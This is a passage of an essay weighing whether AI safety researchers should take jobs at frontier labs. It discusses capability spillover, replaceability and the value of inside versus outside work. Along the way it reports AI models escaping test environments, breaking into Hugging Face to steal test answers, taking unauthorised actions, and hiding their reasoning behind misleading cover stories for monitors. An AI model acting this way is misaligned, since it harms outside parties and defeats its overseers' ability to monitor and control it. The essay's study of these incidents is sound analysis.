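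Another commenter argued from this last point that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and that otherwise it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that in most of science and engineering, the main effect of any work is to make something happen sooner, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the total negative. He is right on both points, but his reply also limits his own defence, because if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway too.

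The argument that Christiano found most compelling against his own work on RLHF matters more to a job candidate today. The more advanced methods he hoped to build on RLHF needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. He also thought the main argument for harm was that safety-minded people helped to train language models at all, not that they worked on RLHF.

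RLHF was a new technique in a small field. A safety researcher who joins a lab now could have as large a commercial effect only by removing an obstacle that keeps a model from selling, and doing so sooner than the lab's product teams would.

### Methods that capabilities teams reuse

A safety team that finds a better way to judge answers to hard questions has also found a better way to train models to answer them. A single recruit noticeably speeds up capabilities if she solves a problem that is holding them back and that the much larger capabilities teams would not have solved soon.

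In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, to investigate which kinds of safety work are separable from capabilities. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and calculated the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a capabilities score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

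| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
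| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks track general ability at least as well as a typical capabilities test does. A lab could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The relationship is reversed in the last two rows. More capable models were more sycophantic, so scaling up would not fix sycophancy by itself.

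The correlations show that more capable models do better on some safety tests, but not that safety research makes models more capable. A low correlation does not rule out spillover, since a less sycophantic assistant might sell better. A measure that tracks ability across many models can also still isolate a safety property in experiments on a single model, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge for one measure of how well models judge their own uncertainty. But if a lab judges its alignment team by a benchmark like MT-Bench, the team can succeed by doing capabilities work, so a candidate can ask at an interview how the team is judged.

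More recent figures mostly concern how much labs put into safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examines this using the labs' publications. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute (the processing power used for research) went to safety. That estimate is based on best-effort labels for a single week. Neither approach shows how the safety work affected capabilities.

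In Gan's own model, a regulator must decide in advance how a lab should divide its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers, without knowing how well safety research works or whether it also advances capabilities (spillover). Not knowing how well safety research works makes little difference. In the ten scenarios without spillover, the regulator's fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what an informed choice from the same set of rules would achieve. When spillover is possible, the gap can reach 5.9 points in one version of the model, and learning whether spillover is present would close it completely. In that case, the uninformed regulator allocates too little compute to safety research, because spillover offsets some of the delay that allocating more would cause. These results depend on Gan's assumptions, including a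 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, but they suggest that measuring real spillover would be very valuable.

Safety research uses chips that capabilities research could have used, an effect that the same model includes but Rogero's argument leaves out. With Gan's baseline numbers, taking one percentage point of a lab's compute away from capabilities research delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by 0.11 months, or about three days. A safety researcher who persuaded her lab to make that change might slow the lab down by more than her results speed it up. The change wouldn't slow the lab down in this way if it instead took chips it uses to serve customers.

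### Reputation and competition

Safety teams plausibly help labs recruit, lobby and sell, but people who claim this mostly assert it without giving evidence. One more recruit adds to the effect only if some engineer, customer or legislator trusts the lab more because she works there, which is unlikely for a junior researcher and more likely for a well-known one. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, worried that his move would signal more approval of the company than he felt, and published his reservations partly to correct that impression. Few recruits have an audience for such a statement. Organisations that recommend lab jobs to thousands of readers may do more for the labs' reputations than any one recruit, and a commenter under the "net harmful" post asked 80,000 Hours about this.

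Competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do more damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes safety as a contest between the capability level a developer has reached and the highest level it can handle safely. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety research before a stronger one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

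A single recruit speeds up the race between labs only if her work makes her lab noticeably stronger and its rivals respond by speeding up more than they would have anyway. ChatGPT may well have had that effect, but few individual safety projects could. A whole company could more plausibly have it. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic's good effects probably outweigh the harm from its part in the race, and that the field would look worse without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also notes that the comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would do if the company didn't exist.

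### Which jobs carry the most spillover?

Carlsmith thinks that parts of the AI safety community have been too "fastidious" about safety work that might accelerate capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. Others who know the field well differ widely. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and published the 11 replies it received. It had picked people with a range of views, so the replies show how widely opinions vary but not which are most common. The question covered ordinary capabilities jobs as well as safety jobs.

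One respondent thought it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or to do anything else that draws more companies into the field. Another said people worry too much about speeding up capabilities, because one engineer's effect is usually small and other benefits can easily outweigh it.

Part of this disagreement is about how to calculate one researcher's effect on progress. One respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person increases the total by 1/6,000. If everyone contributed equally, that person's year of full-time capabilities work would bring AI forward by an hour and a half, which adds less than 2 microdooms at the rate used above. But another respondent described a small field in which the best researchers each account for a large part of all progress. Christiano guessed that his own contribution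 was roughly 20 times the conference average. The average probably underestimates the effect of a candidate who is good enough for a frontier lab.

The most useful reply distinguished kinds of work by their effect on a model. Aligning an existing language model makes it more useful without greatly improving its understanding of the world, and many researchers see that understanding as a key source of misalignment risk. Work that makes it cheaper to train large models with such an understanding is more dangerous, because it removes an obstacle to building much more powerful systems. On this view, knowing that a project counts as "capabilities" work is little help in judging whether it is good or bad.

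Spillover into capabilities is greatest in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. An engineer who makes pretraining more efficient is doing capabilities research, even if she joined the lab to work on safety. The respondent advised against such work, even as a career step, unless it clearly benefits alignment or is done with careful precautions against misuse of the results.

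Product safety staff stop a chatbot from abusing its users or helping them commit crimes. Their work adds little to what the underlying model can do, but it may determine whether the company can release the model. It speeds up capabilities indirectly, by increasing revenue and competition, as RLHF did.

Interpretability is harder to judge. Rogero grants that it has promising uses but fears that people who understood neural networks deeply could also make them more efficient. So far this is a worry about what the research might achieve. If interpretability never yields that much understanding, it will produce neither the efficiency gains nor much benefit for alignment.

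Evaluations measure abilities without adding to them, but they can still speed up capabilities if developers train towards the test or a striking demonstration shows competitors what is possible. An independent evaluator who publishes the same test runs the same risk, so this spillover is a weak reason to prefer an outside job. In the earlier calculation, the spillover would lower o2 as well as raise c.

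Secrecy matters in all four jobs. Two of the more pessimistic respondents said that anyone who must advance capabilities should at least keep the results private. One of them said, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." But publishing also lets other labs benefit from safety research. A researcher whose findings advance both safety and capabilities therefore has to choose between spreading both and limiting both.

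### Would someone else do the job anyway?

Many people who take lab jobs say that if they refused, someone else would take the job. If so, a recruit's marginal effect is only the difference between the two people, which does not necessarily favour joining. Suppose the next candidate would be 80% as effective in every respect. In the first worked example, b then falls from 50 to 10 microdooms and c from 20 to 4. Because o1 is also 10, the researcher would do no more good at the lab than elsewhere, even if she were certain that alignment was tractable. She should therefore stay out unless her outside job is just as easy to fill.

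Replaceability favours joining when the next candidate would cause the same spillover but do less for safety. A commenter under the "net harmful" post argued that the lab would otherwise fill the job with someone less skilled and less concerned about safety, and would still get nearly all the publicity. Rogero replies that such arguments seem to rest on three assumptions: the recruit is no better than her replacement at advancing capabilities, her work would meaningfully improve safety, and policy is a lost cause, so she could do nothing better outside the lab. Rogero thinks giving up on policy is a mistake. A recruit who stands out more for her concern about safety than for her engineering can be replaceable as an engineer and still improve safety, but this is harder to believe of someone the lab hired for exceptional technical skill.

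The philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) is a well-known defence of replaceability. He argued that taking a lucrative job, even in a morally controversial industry, and donating much of the pay can be better than working for a charity, because whoever would otherwise have taken the job would have done most of the same harm but probably would not have made the donations.

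MacAskill's argument works less well for a safety researcher than for a banker. A banker's donations are separate from the bank's business, so a replacement could do the same harm without making the donations. In safety research, the benefits and the spillover often come from the same piece of work. The argument also assumes a queue of similar applicants, but 80,000 Hours thinks talent is scarce enough at frontier labs for an extra candidate to add to the total. Finally, the argument applies to one job at a time. The "net harmful" post points out that if the whole safety community stopped recommending lab jobs, this would publicly warn many people that the work might need restricting. One person declining an offer sends a much weaker signal.

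### Joining an organisation one thinks harmful

A researcher might conclude that she would do more good than harm at a lab and still think it wrong to work there. Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops them, and tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. The consequences seem to favour accepting. Williams thought that judging only by consequences left out George's integrity, because it treats what George does as no more his responsibility than what other people will do if he refuses.

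In a footnote, Carlsmith says that, as a first approximation, a new employee should expect to strengthen whatever her institution is already doing, so if it does harm on balance, she probably will too. Her own work can outweigh that harm if it does enough good, though she has to judge this case by case and allow for her biases. Even then, taking part might break a moral rule that good results do not override. She might also think she should follow the policy she would want everyone in a similar position to adopt, since their choices are likely to resemble hers.

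He does not try to settle all this. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, but says his decision did not depend on that. He has a fairly strong intuition that some people are right to work on safety at AI companies, including companies he thinks are more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. If the intuition is reliable, showing that a company does net harm does not show that nobody should work there.

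This is a reasonable argument against a blanket rule, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks Carlsmith's colleagues are doing wrong. One reader complained that he had overlooked the obvious alternative of opposing the companies by working for an international treaty. That objection is about what else he could do, and Carlsmith had said he was still unsure whether he could do better work elsewhere. Whether the job is permissible is a separate question, because for someone who accepts a rule against helping to build dangerous AI, no break-even probability is low enough to justify it.

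### When AI systems do more of the research

As labs automate their research, one person may come to direct work that once needed a whole team, which could increase both her benefits and her spillover. If both became ten times larger and her outside option stayed the same, the break-even probability in the first example would fall from 0.5 to 0.31, because the outside option would be smaller relative to them.

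However, automation may not increase the researcher's safety benefit and her spillover by the same factor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automation could accelerate both safety and capabilities research, but that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a training method and keep those that raise a score, but nobody has an equally good score for whether a model would behave well once it could escape control. If automation multiplied the researcher's safety benefit by three and her spillover by ten, the break-even probability would rise to 0.61.

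## What can be done only inside a lab, and what only outside?

Besides the harm from spillover, the interpretability researcher has to estimate how much good she would do at the lab and elsewhere, which depends on the kind of work. Some kinds are possible only inside a frontier lab and others only outside one, and most are worth more in one of the two cases.

| Work | If current methods can align AI | If they cannot |
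|---|---|---|
| **Inside** | | |
| Research on unreleased models | Finds and fixes failures before release | Gives early evidence that the methods fail |
| Experiments with a lab's computing power | Show which methods keep working in larger models | Show where they break down |
| Getting a technique into the released model | Makes a widely used system safer | Makes an unsafe system look safe and sell better |
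| Shaping the model's written principles | Affects which aims the system pursues | Does little, because the system does not reliably follow them |
| Internal decisions | Delay a release until a fix is ready | Could stop a training run, though rivals may continue |
| First sight of danger signs | Leaves more time for a fix | Could support a halt, if outsiders believe the warning |
| **Outside** | | |
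| Independent evaluation | Catches failures the lab missed or played down | Gives governments evidence they can trust |
| Public criticism | Presses careless labs to use methods that work | Builds support for a halt |
| Law and treaty design | Can make every lab use those methods | Prepares a way to carry out a halt |
| Research no lab would fund | Adds little unless labs take it up | May find a different approach |

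The two columns differ most on getting a technique into a released model, because that work protects users in one case and misleads them in the other.

Written principles are unusual because they matter most when alignment is easy. If developers can reliably give a system whatever aims they choose, their choices matter a great deal, including whether the system would help a small group seize power. A strong optimist, who had little to do at the lab in the three-scenario example, might therefore do a lot of good by working on the principles, though few people get to write them.

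The inside work in the right-hand column mostly depends on people outside. Evidence that current methods fail is of little use unless somebody has already worked out what a halt would involve, and the people who draft laws need that evidence. Inside work is therefore more valuable when other people are already doing the outside work, and vice versa.

Research done inside a lab also has a shorter route into a real system. A researcher about to join a lab's safety team listed reasons for and against the move on the Effective Altruism Forum. She pointed out that someone in her management line would have the job of persuading colleagues to use her work. An outsider has to hope the right people read her paper and change their plans. The shorter route matters more if powerful AI is only a few years away.

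Computing power is a less certain advantage. 80,000 Hours notes that several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, reportedly in part because the company had not given their team the 20% of its compute that it had publicly promised. A candidate should ask how much compute the team she would join actually receives.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic calls this need a major reason for its existence, and gives four arguments:

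- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and researchers may make little progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
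- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

The arguments Anthropic published in March 2023 are good reasons to study large models, but those models need not be unreleased. The best models that anyone can download today are far more capable than those Anthropic used to develop Constitutional AI, so outsiders can now work on that method and on debate. They can also compare open-weight models of different sizes, though they can't check whether a trend continues in a lab's newest system.

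Some important results have come from work that didn't require a job at a lab. In 2025, Owain Evans of the non-profit Truthful AI and several colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This happened with GPT-4o, which the group trained through OpenAI's commercial service, and with an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters.

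Outsiders have also started lines of research. The forum list's example is AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Redwood Research pioneered it, and the labs took it up later. According to the list, most promising safety agendas began outside the labs.

The first and fourth arguments are stronger because they concern the most capable systems. But they show that researchers need access to those systems, and a job at a lab is only one way to get it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes how an outside test exposed a serious failure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, one of two incidents that led the company to pause some training.

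A larger example of negotiated access followed a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one unreleased, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Redwood concluded that the models had been pursuing a high score rather than a longer-term scheme. The distinction matters for how hard alignment is, because developers can probably change what they reward more easily than they can find a hidden scheme.

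This access had limits. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), METR and Redwood called the investigation brief, and many people in the field want evaluators to have more access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to expand access. But an evaluator who needs a company's permission can lose access, while an employee does not have to negotiate for each set of records.

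Anthropic accepts that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous systems, but says that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It adds that research is not enough, and that somebody has to build an organisation that can quickly put the results into real systems. For many candidates, helping to build that organisation is a better reason to join than access to models.

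If the interpretability researcher is developing a general tool, it may make little difference whether she works on the lab's newest model or the best open-weight one. To find out whether a particular unreleased model hides its reasoning, she needs either the job or the lab's permission to study it.

### Can an insider raise the alarm?

Rogero agrees that somebody should be able to warn the world, but doubts that a new recruit would be that person. Labs are likely to keep the most important information for senior staff, and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because a lab that can't legally fire her can still move her away from sensitive research. She may therefore wait until it is too late. Evidence that seems obvious to her also may not persuade anyone outside, especially if no single event marks when AI becomes too dangerous.

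The victim of an attack can see things that the developer has missed. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The case was also much easier to understand than most evidence of misalignment, because a real company had been broken into.

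The break-in alarmed many lab employees. On 28 July, staff from several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,171 signatures at an early count and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

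The letter weakens Rogero's claim that an insider can warn only once. A lab could hardly sideline hundreds of employees for signing a statement that its own leaders had signed, and the same people could sign another. The letter also carried weight that outsiders could not have given it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning people should heed.

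But signing was safe partly because the request was modest. The letter did not call on any company to slow down at the time, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause then. A demand to stop training would have been a harder test of what employees can safely say. One more recruit would add one name to a list of 1,300.

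Individuals may still take a risk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. They said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, and that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but employees who believe the researchers will be more reluctant to share evidence. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, according to 80,000 Hours.

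The best evidence that insiders see danger early is *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November that drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of those models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

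These sources warned the public without giving up their jobs, which again counts against the one-chance objection. But they spoke anonymously about models that outsiders can't examine, so readers have to take much of the report on trust. So Rogero's point about unclear evidence still holds.

The sources also disagreed about what to do. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Seeing more of the evidence had evidently not led them to the same estimate of t, the probability that alignment is tractable. A candidate who takes a lab job to settle that question may be disappointed.

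Another debate was over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would make a lab job more valuable for seeing danger, since the public would no longer have access to the most capable systems. It would also make independent evaluation more valuable, because outsiders would have no other way to check the lab's claims about them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

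Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, gives some support to Rogero's claim about seniority. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported in September. Senior staff may worry more because they have access to more information, or because they have had longer to think about the problem. If access is the reason, a recruit could spend years at the lab before learning anything worth warning about.

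### Can an insider change what the lab does?

Rogero thinks nobody entering the field now could do much to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside a lab. A recruit would have to reach an influential position without adopting the company's outlook, push the company to act against its commercial interests, and withstand the backlash long enough to make a difference. Even then, the most reckless lab would set the pace for the rest.

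80,000 Hours is only a little more hopeful. It suggests that an employee can become part of a company's conscience, especially at a small company, but that this probably should not be a big reason to take the job. Criticism from a high performer carries more weight, so an employee should spend almost all her time doing her own work well.

Staff are much more powerful when they act together, though they don't always use that power for safety. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave, and Altman regained control and replaced the board.

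Most safety procedures leave the final decision to executives. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. A researcher could therefore supply the crucial evidence and still have no say in the decision.

Such procedures may be the clearest case of successful steering. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies that companies have since written. One shared element is a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the company can put suitable safeguards in place.

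In 2026, two labs did stop some of their training:

- In August, OpenAI revealed that it had paused some training for two weeks. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company pointed to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities.
- About two weeks later, Anthropic said that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had earlier said that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety guardrails, according to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.
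- OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. On 23 October the company said that it had resumed, having tightened security and barred internet access.

Some people in the industry credited the July letter with the first two pauses. The timing fits, but the letter had not asked for pauses, and both companies cited the security failures. Those failures also prompted the letter, so they could explain both the letter and the pauses. Worried employees may have made the companies respond faster or more openly, but no one can observe what a less worried staff would have achieved.

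The pauses changed how the labs train models more than how powerful they intend to make them. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. In April, Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work. But OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after announcing its first pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step and said the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits instead of ad hoc decisions.

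This fits Rogero's view that competition limits what one lab will do. Altman seems to see the same obstacle. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. But Rogero's claim that commercial incentives have already won is too strong, because stopping training for weeks is expensive for a company in a race.

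Insiders may soon have a more regular way to influence such decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward). If OpenAI follows this rule strictly, the people who write and review the documentation could delay a run as part of their ordinary work, but if executives treat it as a formality, those people will be helping to make a dangerous run look responsible.

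Governments have slowed the labs as well. In 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted the use of finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. They still show that officials can override a lab's commercial plans, which makes it harder to dismiss policy work as hopeless. Nolan describes the controls as having few rules and little transparency, so outside policy experts have plenty to improve.

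Ordinary legislation has so far had a milder effect on the most careful companies. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice, and said that some of its internal practices already exceed what the law requires. Such a law does more to change a company that would otherwise take fewer precautions, and no employee of OpenAI or Anthropic can impose precautions on a rival.

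### Skill, seniority and crowding

Two people who agree completely about AI can still have good reasons to choose different jobs. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that alignment is tractable. One is an excellent engineer with no interest in policy, and the other is a policy specialist who is also competent at technical work. The numbers below are invented and, as before, are in microdooms.

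| | Engineer | Policy specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at the lab if alignment is tractable (b) | 50 | 20 |
| Harm at the lab if it is not (c) | 20 | 5 |
| Benefit elsewhere if it is tractable (o1) | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit elsewhere if it is not (o2) | 5 | 40 |
| Break-even probability | 0.38 | 0.82 |

The engineer should join the lab and the policy specialist should not. If they agree on t, their choices differ unless t is above 0.82, when both should join, or below 0.38, when neither should.

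Character affects these numbers too. 80,000 Hours thinks a lab job suits people who understand the risks very well, keep questioning the effect of their work, and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. It also thinks they should be financially and psychologically ready to leave. 80,000 Hours has heard of labs encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try other roles instead. Someone who would find that hard to refuse should expect a lower b and a higher c than she would from her technical ability alone.

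Seniority matters most for steering. In the earlier spillover example, each day of delay to powerful AI averted about 27 microdooms. If a two-week pause at one lab delayed powerful AI by two days, it would avert about 55. A senior researcher who made the pause 20 percentage points more likely would avert 11 microdooms, more than the engineer's outside option is worth in either case. A recruit who made it 0.1 percentage points more likely would avert about 0.05.

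Junior researchers may instead join a lab to learn. 80,000 Hours considers frontier labs among the best places to gain skills and connections for later work in AI safety. Rogero replies that anyone good enough for a lab to hire as a machine-learning researcher can probably already do high-quality research elsewhere, and that labs offer little mentorship. A lab job can also make it harder to move later. Governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in the company she would have to judge, and high pay keeps some people in jobs they think they should leave.

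A recruit will probably also work on someone else's research agenda unless she is quite senior. That suits someone who believes in the agenda and works well in a large team. Someone with an unusual idea of her own may do better at a university or a small non-profit, even if she is more optimistic about current methods than most lab staff.

According to the forum list, too many talented people may be gathering at the labs, which have fewer safety jobs than people who want them. 80,000 Hours thinks the labs are short of talent. Both can be true, because a job can attract hundreds of applicants but only a few who could do it well. A lab can then easily replace a candidate who barely passes the interview, but not an exceptional one.

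Crowding lowers the value of the next recruit even when she is excellent, because her colleagues have already taken the most promising projects. If crowding halved both her benefit and her spillover in the first worked example, the break-even probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. Her work outside a lab would probably become more valuable at the same time, since every evaluator or government adviser who moves to a lab leaves a gap. Government institutes find these gaps especially hard to fill because they can't match the labs' pay.

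The right choice therefore depends on what other people with the same beliefs have already done. If a hundred equally capable researchers all had a t of 0.6 and ignored each other's choices, they might all join the same lab. They would probably do more good if some of them went to METR or a government institute, even if none of them changed their mind about alignment.

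## Does a high risk estimate always point away from the labs?

Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50%. One, a technical pessimist, fears that nobody will find an adequate alignment technique in time, but expects labs to use one if it exists. The other, a political pessimist, expects adequate techniques to exist, but fears that labs won't use them, because they cost money and a rival that skipped them could release its models sooner.

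Both pessimists think that avoiding a catastrophe requires researchers to find a technique and labs then to use it. Suppose the technical pessimist gives the first step a 55% chance and the second a 90% chance, while the political pessimist gives them 90% and 55%. Each multiplies her two numbers and gets a 49.5% chance of success. A research project that improved the odds of finding a technique by a tenth would raise that chance by 2.1 percentage points on the technical pessimist's numbers, but by only 0.45 points on the political pessimist's. For a campaign that improved the odds of labs using a technique by a tenth, the two figures would be swapped.

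The technical pessimist should therefore work on alignment, or on getting more time for it. The best place to do that depends on what she thinks of current methods, and her 50% risk estimate doesn't help her choose. If she thinks those methods just need more work, the best place may be a lab. If she thinks the field needs a different approach, it may be a university or a non-profit.

The political pessimist could make existing techniques cheaper to use, which might well mean working at a lab. She could also help write laws that bind every competitor, or test released models to find out which companies have skipped precautions. If she joins a lab, the most careful one may be a poor choice, because it is the most likely to use the techniques without her help.

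How much she can achieve depends on why the competitors are racing. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example with two countries. Each expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, rushing too looks sensible. But suppose the risk would be only 10% if both went slowly. A country whose rival was going slowly would then add 40 percentage points of risk by rushing, so it might well prefer to go slowly too.

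Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the race is a stag hunt, it might be enough to convince each country that the other is holding back. Carlsmith warns that this fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because it will rush regardless. The political pessimist might then do most good by producing evidence of the danger, and some of the best evidence is inside the labs.

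A researcher can also reach a 50% estimate for other reasons. Guest and colleagues describe a "bad principal problem", in which a system faithfully serves somebody who wants to misuse it. A researcher who mainly fears this should count some successful alignment work as harmful.

According to *Different senses of alignment by default*, some analysts, such as Liron Shapira, give their p(doom) on the assumption that there is no special policy response. Such an estimate describes the danger if governments do nothing new. It isn't a forecast of what will happen, and it doesn't show how much a new policy would help.

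### Adding the chance of a halt

How much a technical pessimist should worry about speeding up a lab depends on what else could prevent a catastrophe. The main alternative to alignment is a halt, in which governments or companies slow or stop frontier development long enough to matter. Combining the two possibilities gives four cases.

| | A halt is feasible | A halt is not feasible |
|---|---|---|
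| **Current methods can align AI** | Lab research and work towards a halt both help, and a halt gives the research more time | Lab research matters most, because it has to succeed at the speed that competition sets |
| **Current methods cannot align AI** | Work towards a halt matters most, and speeding up a lab does serious harm | Neither kind of work changes the odds much |

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described the bottom-right case in his essay "Death with Dignity" (1 April 2022). He imagines that somebody at DeepMind uses interpretability to find signs that a system may be planning to kill people. The managers ask what to do, and nobody knows. The evidence is uncertain and rivals are close behind, so the project continues. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped, Yudkowsky expected Facebook's AI researchers to destroy the world perhaps a year later. In such a world, a recruit who speeds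 up her lab by a day makes the catastrophe happen a day sooner but hardly changes its probability.

That day still matters, because with 8 billion people alive it comes to about 22 million years of life. If the average person would otherwise live another 40 years, losing a day takes as much life from people now alive as 68 microdooms. Losing even an hour and a half, the earlier estimate for an average researcher's year of capabilities work, is equivalent to about four. So a researcher who cares only about people now alive has a reason to stay out of the labs even if she thinks nothing can prevent the catastrophe. She has much less reason if she cares mainly about whether humanity has a long future, because her work barely affects that.

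For a researcher who cares about the long future, the feasibility of a halt can determine whether a high risk estimate points away from the labs. Suppose that if current methods succeed, the benefit of lab work, b, is still 50 microdooms and the benefit of outside work is 10. If current methods fail and a halt is feasible, lab work adds 40 microdooms by making the halt harder, and outside work averts 60. If current methods fail and no halt is feasible, neither job has any effect. The break-even probability then depends on how likely she thinks it is that a halt would be feasible if current methods fail.

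| Chance that a halt is feasible | 0% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

A researcher who gives current methods a 20% chance of working should join the lab if she puts the chance of a feasible halt below 10%, and stay out if she puts it higher. So pessimism about alignment is a strong reason to leave only if the researcher also has some hope of a halt, though in this example that hope can be small. Hope for a different approach to alignment would have much the same effect.

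MIRI's change of strategy fits this pattern. After the release of ChatGPT, MIRI saw policymakers and the public discussing extinction risk more, and better, than before, which it described as a glimmer of hope that governments might act. In 2023 it made policy one of its three objectives, and in its 2024 update it expected policy and communications to take priority over research. MIRI had been deeply pessimistic about alignment well before this, and it changed strategy when it became more hopeful about what governments might do.

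### Safety progress and capability restraint

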